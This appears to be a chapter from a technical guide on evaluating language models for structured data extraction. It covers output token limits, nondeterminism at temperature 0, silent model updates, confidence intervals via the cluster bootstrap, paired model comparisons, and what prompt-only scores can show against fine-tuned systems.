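For the Structured Output Benchmark, Singh and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, with a limit of 2,048 output tokens and with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. These choices are defensible, but each could hide something about how the models perform.

Temperature 0 reduces the variation between runs, so the scores don't show how much answers vary at the default settings that most users have.

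Turning reasoning off could hide what a model can do when it has time to check the text, and reasoning did improve entity extraction in Kim and colleagues' biomedical tests. Singh and colleagues argue that their task is close to looking up values and copying them into a form, and that companies usually run such work without reasoning, which is reasonable for simple forms. Their no-reasoning condition also differed slightly between models, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini could only go down to minimal effort and a distilled DeepSeek model always reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 can't be tested this way because its reasoning is always on.

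The 2,048-token limit could cut off long answers, and an answer that doesn't parse scores zero. This is probably a minor problem for short records, but the same limit would cut off nearly every complete answer for the research papers in *ExtractBench*, where the reference records average about 25,000 tokens.

### When the token limit looks like poor extraction

Verma measured the effect of the limit on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using one small open model with the same prompts and scoring throughout.

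| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The 52% accuracy in the middle row is misleading because it looks like a plausible score for a mediocre model. The problem shows only in the share of answers cut off. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 on average, leaving none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

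When the output token limit cuts off an extraction, the effect on the score depends on the parser. Suppose a contract contains 40 records and the limit stops the answer after 25 correct ones. A parser that rejects broken JSON gives the document an F1 of 0. A parser that closes the open list and keeps the 25 records gives a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.77, so the model seems to miss records late in long documents. A closed reasoning model can reach the limit before it produces any visible answer. OpenAI marks such a response "incomplete" and gives the token limit as the reason, but a program that reads only the text will miss this.

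OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. Verma recommends raising the output token limit on held-out examples until almost no answer reaches it and the score stops rising. The evaluator should repeat this after any change of model or effort. The report should give the limit, the typical and longest answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit and the stopping conditions.

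### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score z_i. The probability of picking that token at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), summing over all tokens j

As the temperature T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but it often doesn't because the raw scores fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and got slightly different token probabilities each time.

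They attribute this to the way providers serve many users at once, drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025):

1. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds up numbers. Computers round after each step, so a different order can change the last digits of a total. Requests may also go to different types of processor.
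3. The change almost never matters. But if "organization" has a probability of 0.4501 for Rapid Wien and "location" has 0.4499, it can swap them.
4. The model writes each further token on the basis of the earlier ones, so a single swap can change everything after it.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these fluctuations on several kinds of processor and found them large for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1. Extraction should therefore be fairly stable on obvious names and unstable on the doubtful cases that label definitions are meant to settle. A model that reasons first writes many more tokens, so there are more chances for one token to be swapped for another.

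Repeating a run usually changes individual answers much more than it changes the overall score. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting, all had a success rate close to 96%, although the number of valid results differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements tested. *M-GATE* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated runs changed accuracy by a few points, with the largest changes for reasoning models. That is enough to reverse many published rankings, so a single run can't reliably show which of two close models is better.

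### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this problem widely known in 2023 with a paper on how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing over time. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the paper compared openly different versions. It is therefore evidence that a new version can change results, but not that a provider alters a model while keeping its version name.

Some model names refer to more than one model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. All nine providers in their survey offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that stays fixed to one version, and none gave outsiders a way to check which model was answering. Chat websites are worse for evaluation because no provider disclosed the exact version behind its chatbot. Six of the nine also have terms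 that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, so an evaluator should read the terms before publishing.

A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed version. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a fixed ID constant, but it may update the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the sampling code, and it says this occasionally changes behaviour slightly.

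The best measurements of changes in model services come from Chauvin and colleagues, who queried 189 services every hour for more than four months. They requested a single token each time and compared the average token probabilities from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights that other companies host. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, one in xAI's Grok 4, and one in GPT-4o as hosted by Azure. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also requires token probabilities, which the newest closed models don't return.

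Without token probabilities, ordinary randomness is easy to mistake for drift. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and a version that failed one the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure may have changed, but an unchanged model could also have given two different answers. A better check is to run the same 20 development documents several times on the first day of the evaluation and several times on the last. If scores differ more between the two days than within each day, something has probably changed.

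Withdrawal of the model is the more certain threat to repeatability. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after the date in its ID. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to the model fail after that. Other researchers can then still rescore the saved answers, but they can't test a new prompt on the same model.

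### The standard error of an accuracy score

Even a perfectly repeatable model would get a different score on a different set of documents. If a model fills one field correctly in a share p of n independent documents, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 200 documents has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either side of the score, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many documents, or 800. Sampling error also explains why the best prompt in Du and colleagues' tests kept changing when they redrew the questions.

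The formula becomes unreliable for small test sets. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the model's true accuracy were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for fewer than a few hundred items and recommends Bayesian methods, which give a sensible interval here.

A more common mistake in extraction is to treat every field as independent. If a scan is blurred or a supplier uses an odd layout, many fields in the same document go wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for test items that come in related groups. For groups of m items, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of roughly

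√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. Suppose the 200 values are ten fields from each of 20 documents, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is √3.7, or 1.92, so the standard error rises from 2.8 to 5.4 points and the interval widens to almost 11 points either way. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites cases where the clustered error is over three times the ordinary one.

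### An interval for F1

F1 is a ratio of sums, so the formula for a simple share doesn't apply to it. Resampling whole documents, known as the cluster bootstrap, handles both the ratio and the dependence within documents:

1. For each of the n test documents, save the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A failed answer counts as a document with no records found.
2. Draw n documents at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
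3. Add up the counts of the drawn documents and calculate F1 once.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and sort the results.
5. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Four invented documents are enough to show the arithmetic, though far too few for a real interval.

| Document | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
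| B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 3 |

F1 over all four documents is 48/68, or 0.71. A draw of A, A, C and D gives 50/68, or 0.74, and a draw of B, C, C and D gives 34/62, or 0.55. Document C moves the score a lot, so the interval will be wide. The evaluator can calculate these scores without new requests to the model. If several documents come from one supplier, the evaluator should draw suppliers instead of documents.

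### Comparing two models on the same documents

Suppose model A fills a field correctly in 164 of 200 documents and model B in 152, a lead of 6 points. If each model had been tested on a different 200 documents, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −2 to 14 points, and the lead could easily be chance. When both models see the same documents, hard documents lower both scores, so their effect on the difference largely cancels out. Only documents that exactly one model gets right affect the difference, and their number determines its uncertainty.

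| | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly agree | 16 | 4 | 6 points | 1.7 to 10.3 |
| Models often disagree | 36 | 24 | 6 points | −1.5 to 13.5 |

In the first case the lead is probably real. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur in about 1.2% of such tests.

For F1, the evaluator can use a paired permutation test. In each round, a program swaps the two models' counts on each document with probability one half, then calculates the difference in F1 over all documents. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. To get an interval for the difference in F1, the program resamples documents as before but calculates both models' F1 on each draw and records the difference.

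Comparing many models can produce false findings. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and on average about two of those pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The evaluator can choose in advance the few comparisons that matter, or use a correction for multiple tests, which *evalci* includes.

### Repeated runs are not extra documents

Suppose five runs on the same 200 documents give F1 scores of 0.781, 0.786, 0.779, 0.784 and 0.780. Their mean is 0.782 and their standard deviation is 0.003. Reporting "0.782 ± 0.003" makes the score look more precise than it is, because the 0.003 only measures how much the score varies when the evaluator sends the same documents again. The document bootstrap might give an interval from 0.74 to 0.82, which estimates how much the score could change with other documents of the same kind. More runs make the mean more stable,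 but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set.

Pooling the five runs and treating them as 1,000 documents is also wrong, because it would cut the standard error for an accuracy of 80% from 2.8 to 1.3 points without adding any documents. To combine the two sources of variation properly, the evaluator resamples documents and includes the counts from all five runs each time a document is drawn.

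Three to five runs are usually enough to see whether the model is stable. If the runs differ by much less than the width of the document interval, labelling more documents is a better use of money than making further requests.

### A record sheet

The model and run in the example below are invented. If privacy or a licence prevents the evaluator from publishing the documents, others can still recalculate the intervals and paired tests from the counts for each document.

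| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test data | 200 supplier invoices from 200 suppliers, test set version 1.2 |
| Model ID and platform | acme-large-2026-09-01, on the developer's own interface |
| Dates | 1 to 3 December 2026 |
| Model name returned with the answers | acme-large-2026-09-01 in all 1,000 |
| System prompt, user prompt and demonstrations | full text, in the order sent |
| Temperature | not accepted by this model |
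| Reasoning effort | medium, set explicitly; median of 1,900 reasoning tokens |
| Output token limit | 32,000; 1 of 1,000 answers reached it |
| Structured output mode | on; schema as sent, with the library version |
| Fallback to another model | off |
| Runs | 5, with each document in a separate request |
| Retries | one, for answers cut off at the limit |
| Unusable answers | 6 of 1,000: 3 refusals, 2 empty, 1 cut off again |
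| Scoring | strict match, micro-F1, unusable answers counted as no records; version of the scoring program |
| Score | F1 0.782, 95% interval 0.74 to 0.82 from 10,000 draws of documents |
| Spread between runs | 0.779 to 0.786 |
| Drift check | 20 development documents, three runs each on the first and last day; no difference beyond that between runs |
| Saved files | raw answers with stop reasons, and counts for each document and run |

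## What a prompt-only score says about a model

In the invented record sheet, acme-large has an F1 of 0.782. That score depends on the prompt, output format, scoring rule and reference labels as well as the model. The table shows how much F1 changed in three experiments that each varied one of those four and kept the models and documents the same.

| What changed | Models and documents | F1 before | F1 after |
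|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: definitions added to the label names | Claude Opus 4.6, US financial filings | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Format: inline brackets instead of character offsets | average of eight fine-tuned open models, two general entity datasets | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Scoring: near-identical spans also accepted | GPT-5.4 mini, German court decisions | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The rows come from Goyal and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and *NER-D*, in that order. The models in the middle row were trained on the task in each format, so a score depends on the format even after training. Scores also depend on the reference labels. Correcting the labels in TACRED raised the F1 of trained systems by 0.14 on average.

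Evaluators mostly use prompt-only scores to support one of three claims: that a setup works on a certain kind of document, that one model beats another, or that a model cannot do the task. The third claim has often rested on comparisons with systems trained for the task, which began soon after ChatGPT appeared.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 against trained systems

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared ChatGPT, prompted without demonstrations, with the best published trained system on each of 14 datasets. The table gives F1 on nine of them.

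| Task | Dataset | ChatGPT | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | BBN | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Entity typing | OntoNotes | 0.734 | 0.721 |
| Entities | CoNLL-2003 | 0.672 | 0.946 |
| Entities | OntoNotes | 0.511 | 0.919 |
| Relation classification | SemEval-2010 | 0.425 | 0.913 |
| Relation classification | TACRED | 0.203 | 0.756 |
| Event arguments | ACE 2005 | 0.289 | 0.735 |
| Event detection | ACE 2005 | 0.171 | 0.758 |
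| Relations, with entities to find | ACE 2005 | 0.045 | 0.730 |

ChatGPT won only on entity typing, where the evaluator marks the entity and the model only picks its type. Li and colleagues concluded that it handles simple tasks well and struggles with complex ones. But the datasets with the largest gaps also have the most conventions to learn. TACRED has 41 relation types, and about 79% of its entity pairs have no relation. A model that keeps reporting plausible relations the annotators did not count will have very low precision on TACRED.

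In the same study, three experts judged the answers that ChatGPT gave without a label set, on about 200 sampled items per dataset. They accepted 93.3% of the entity answers on CoNLL-2003, whereas only 69.0% of its answers matched the reference when it had the labels. For relations on SemEval-2010, the figures were 84.3% and 43.3%. The experts' test was more lenient, but the figures still suggest that many of the "errors" on names and relations were departures from the label set, not misreadings of the text. For complete events, the experts rejected 71% of the answers even under this lenient test, which is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT lacked some of the skill in 2023.

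Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4. The table expresses its F1 as a share of the best trained system's F1.

| Task (dataset) | Best trained F1 | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about a given feature (restaurant reviews) | 0.749 | 116% | 117% |
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 0.946 | 76% | 83% |
| Relation triplets (CoNLL-2004) | 0.788 | 34% | 47% |
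| Nested entities (ACE 2005) | 0.875 | 28% | 51% |
| Triggers and arguments together (ACE 2005) | 0.573 | 6.5% | 45% |

GPT-4 could extract events better than the 6.5% suggests. With five examples, it reached 45% of the trained model's score, which fits the other signs that the prompt was faulty. It still trailed badly, so the prompt does not explain the whole gap.

### Comparisons in 2026

Trained systems now include fine-tuned language models. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on four entity datasets. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.939 on CoNLL-2003, just above the best of the five older trained systems they listed (0.936). On the biomedical GENIA data, the best fine-tuned language model scored 0.04 below the best specialized model.

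The only closed model in that comparison is GPT-3, with a "zero-shot" F1 of 0.90 on CoNLL-2003 from an earlier study. That score is hard to reconcile with the 0.72 that GPT-4 scored without examples. Zhan and colleagues describe the earlier study as one of in-context learning, so GPT-3 was probably given examples.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, from June 2026, tested more recent closed models on relation classification. Each prompt contained a sentence with two marked entities and the list of allowed relations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received no demonstrations and ran at their default reasoning effort, which is none for GPT-5.4. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, ignoring capitalization, spacing and quotation marks. The small models had trained on up to 200,000 labelled examples. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in the table also received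 no demonstrations.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| SemEval-2010 | 0.864 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| CoNLL-2004 | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| NYT11 | 0.812 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| GIDS | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| Re-DocRED | 0.727 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| REBEL | 0.906 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

Even a fine-tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters beat both closed models, averaging 0.828 with two demonstrations in its prompt. The paper attributes this lead to training on the task and does not conclude that small models are inherently stronger. A RoBERTa classifier, an older kind of model, also beat both closed models after training.

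This is a strong reason for a company that already has thousands of labelled examples to train a small model. It is much weaker evidence about what GPT-5.4 can do, because the model was tested without definitions, examples or reasoning. Closed models have also improved. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 on TACRED and ChatGPT scored 0.20 three years earlier, but the prompts differed.

*NER-D* compared GPT-5.4 mini with three fine-tuned open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on entity extraction. GPT-5.4 mini averaged an F1 of 0.504 over twelve German datasets, and the fine-tuned models averaged 0.731 to 0.747. GPT-5.4 mini received no examples in its prompt, though five examples had raised the open models' scores by 0.04 to 0.06 before fine-tuning. The printed prompt template, which *NER-D* reports using throughout, also tells the model to follow the guidelines of one dataset, NoSta-D. If that line was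 kept for medical and legal texts, it gave the model the wrong rules.

None of these three studies tested the newest closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the size of the current gap is unknown.

### Three explanations for a gap

A prompted model may score lower than a trained one because it lacks the skill, because the prompt didn't explain the annotators' conventions, or because the reference labels and the scoring rule count good answers as wrong.

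Han and colleagues used a test that comes close to isolating skill. They took relations that hold in only one direction, such as a person's birthplace, and swapped the two entities in the prompt. The correct answer then becomes "no relation" regardless of the annotators' habits. On CoNLL-2004, GPT-3.5 switched to that answer in 28% of cases and GPT-4 in 85%. On SemEval-2010, GPT-4 switched in 49%. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on CoNLL-2004 is probably a real gain in reading ability, and GPT-4's failures on SemEval-2010 suggest a real weakness.

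The financial filings are the clearest case of missing conventions. They have 139 types of reported figure, taken from an accounting vocabulary. When Goyal and colleagues added definitions, all eight models improved, by 0.24 to 0.49. Since the weights stayed the same, most of the initial shortfall came from missing information. Guidelines had a similar but smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' biomedical tests.

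In event extraction, exact-match scoring often rejects good answers. *Beyond Exact Match* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rescore 14 event extraction models by meaning. Average precision rose by more than 20%, the ranking changed on most datasets, and exact match had underestimated language models the most. GPT-4o's judgments were imperfect. On a sample of cases that exact match had not already settled, they agreed with human annotators' judgments on 78% of the predicted triggers and 85% of the predicted arguments. Exact-match results agreed on only 29% and 31%, which implies that the annotators accepted roughly 70% of the predictions that exact match had rejected.

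The share of apparent errors that are actually good answers varies greatly between studies. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that finds unstated limitations in scientific papers. Its developers read 100 outputs that matched nothing in the reference, and judged 40 to be correct but more specific than the reference and 27 to be plausibly valid. In the biomedical concept study described earlier, the text supported only 17% of the apparent false positives. Developers may judge their own system generously, and "plausibly valid" is a loose standard, but the two results differ too much for an evaluator to assume a typical share.

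### An experiment that separates them

The experiment needs the prompted model, a trained system if one exists, and a test set small enough for people to check.

1. Run the model twice, once with only the label names and once with the annotators' definitions, boundary rules and a few demonstrations from development documents. Score both runs by strict match. The difference estimates the effect of the missing conventions.
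2. Audit the reference labels as for a frozen test set, using the answers of both the model and the trained system. Correct the labels, allow harmless differences in wording, and rescore everything. The change estimates the effect of rejected good answers.
3. For each record the model still misses, ask a direct question about it in a separate request, such as "Which club did Ana Ruiz leave?" Mix in questions whose answer is not in the document. If the model answers correctly, it can read the passage but failed to report the record. If not, it probably lacks the skill.

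Suppose the F1 scores come out as follows:

| | Original labels, strict match | Corrected labels, harmless differences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model, label names only | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Model, definitions and demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Trained system | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The original gap is 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38. The fuller prompt closes 0.19 of it. The corrected scoring adds 0.09 to the model's score and 0.02 to the trained system's, so it closes another 0.07. That leaves 0.12 to attribute to the direct questions. The split depends slightly on the order of the steps, since with corrected labels the fuller prompt closes 0.17 instead of 0.19.

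An easy additional check is to give the bare prompt to a careful person who has never seen the guidelines. If that person also scores about 0.52, the prompt lacks information that any reader would need. There is no similarly easy way to check the reference labels. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, independent annotators validated the language model that judged matches, but not the reference labels, which came from a single expert.

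*NER-D* contains part of this experiment. Under exact match, GPT-5.4 mini trailed the best fine-tuned model by 0.24. When the scorer also accepted nearly identical spans, the gap shrank to 0.16, so about a third of it came from details such as articles and titles. The study also shows why a trained system is a useful control. On GerPS, a dataset of German administrative texts, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.17, but the fine-tuned models reached only 0.31 to 0.37. The low scores are partly due to the test itself, because the researchers had split the documents into sentences and many of the labels depend on the rest of the document.

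### Whether prompt-only scores are too low or too high

One view is that prompt-only testing underestimates models. Although success shows that a model can do a task, failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. A better prompt, reasoning setting or scorer can reveal ability the model already had, and nobody has tried every prompt. On this view, a bare-prompt score is a lower limit, and comparisons with trained systems are uneven because those systems have learned from thousands of annotators' decisions that the prompt leaves out. The financial filings support this view well, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00 there with label names alone and 0.42 with definitions.

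The opposing view is that published scores are too high. Contamination can raise a closed model's score by an amount that no outsider can measure, and reporting the best of many prompts can raise it further. Legitimate improvements to a prompt also use labelled data, because somebody has to read labelled documents to write good definitions and choose demonstrations. Refining a prompt this way uses data much as training does, so calling the result "zero-shot" overstates how well the model would do on a task nobody has prepared for it.

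Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts on the test set inflates F1 by a few hundredths, far less than the 0.24 to 0.49 that definitions added on the filings. Those gains are imprecise, since 100 documents from that dataset contain only about 30 labelled spans, but all eight models improved. On synthetic financial documents with personal data, however, all eight models did best without definitions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that definitions may have interfered with patterns the models already knew. A language model had drafted the definitions from the label names, so they may also have contradicted the annotators' choices.

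The effect of contamination is harder to measure. Zhan and colleagues tested open models with five examples on CoNLL-2003 and on its corrected version, which is unlikely to be in training data because users have to rebuild it on their own computers. The models scored far below their fine-tuned results on both, so memorized labels were not enough to produce a high score. Memorization may still have raised the scores, and the finding does not cover closed models.

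Whether a prompt-only score is too low or too high therefore depends on the test. It will usually be too low for a bare prompt on recent private documents with an unusual label set, and may well be too high for a much-revised prompt on a famous old benchmark. On TACRED, public since 2017, both errors could affect GPT-5.4's score, and the published figures don't show how far they cancel.

### What each claim requires

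It takes the least evidence to claim that a setup works on certain documents, because that claim covers the model, prompt and format together. Chen, Maddali and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), tested 12 models on notes from a Stanford clinic for lung scarring and inflammation, asking ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. Physicians wrote the rules in the prompts and refined them on ten other patients' notes until GPT-4o made no mistakes there. On the 100 test notes, OpenAI's o1 answered 97.3% of the questions correctly, and three specialists averaged 96.2%. Answers were scored against those specialists' own consensus, which if anything favoured them.

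This is good evidence that the setup works for that clinic's notes. The published 95% interval for o1, 97.1% to 97.4%, is too narrow, since even 1,000 independent answers would give a margin of about one point either way. Accuracy was below average on whether a patient's respiratory symptoms had progressed, generally between 80% and 90%. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 97.5% to 91.1% when it had to choose among seven diagnoses instead of answering yes or no. Someone planning a patient registry would need a separate test for each kind of field.

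Prompt-only scores are not enough to show that one model is better than another, because a shared prompt can favour one of them. In the clinic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instruction to answer only yes or no hurt some newer models, and they acknowledge that refining the prompts with GPT-4o favoured GPT models. The study supports the narrower claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with these prompts. On the financial filings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for last of eight models when the prompt gave only label names and came third when it included definitions.

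The choice of data can also decide a comparison. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by an average of 0.03 on relation classification, but by only 0.01 without REBEL, one of the seven datasets. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* also reports that the closed models seemed to lead on GIDS in an earlier run on a sample, but scored below the fine-tuned models on the full test set. A general claim that one model is better should hold across several prompts, with equal tuning for both models, and after the removal of any single dataset.

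Claiming that a model cannot do a task requires the most evidence, and a single low score is almost never enough. In the same study, one fine-tuned model, SmolLM3-3B, scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning where the label belonged. A version of the same model trained on the same mixture of data averaged 0.78 on the general datasets when given two demonstrations. The study left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because fewer than 11% of its answers on the general datasets were allowed labels. The output limit was 64 tokens, and Gemini may well have used them all on reasoning before it could answer. Neither result is evidence of how well the model classifies relations.

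To argue that a model lacks a skill, an evaluator should show that the model still fails when given the annotators' rules, demonstrations, a high reasoning effort and enough output tokens to answer, on records that two people found independently. The claim should cover only what was tested. For example: "Under these conditions, the model found 31 of 100 job titles that both annotators had found, and answered direct questions about only 12 of the other 69."
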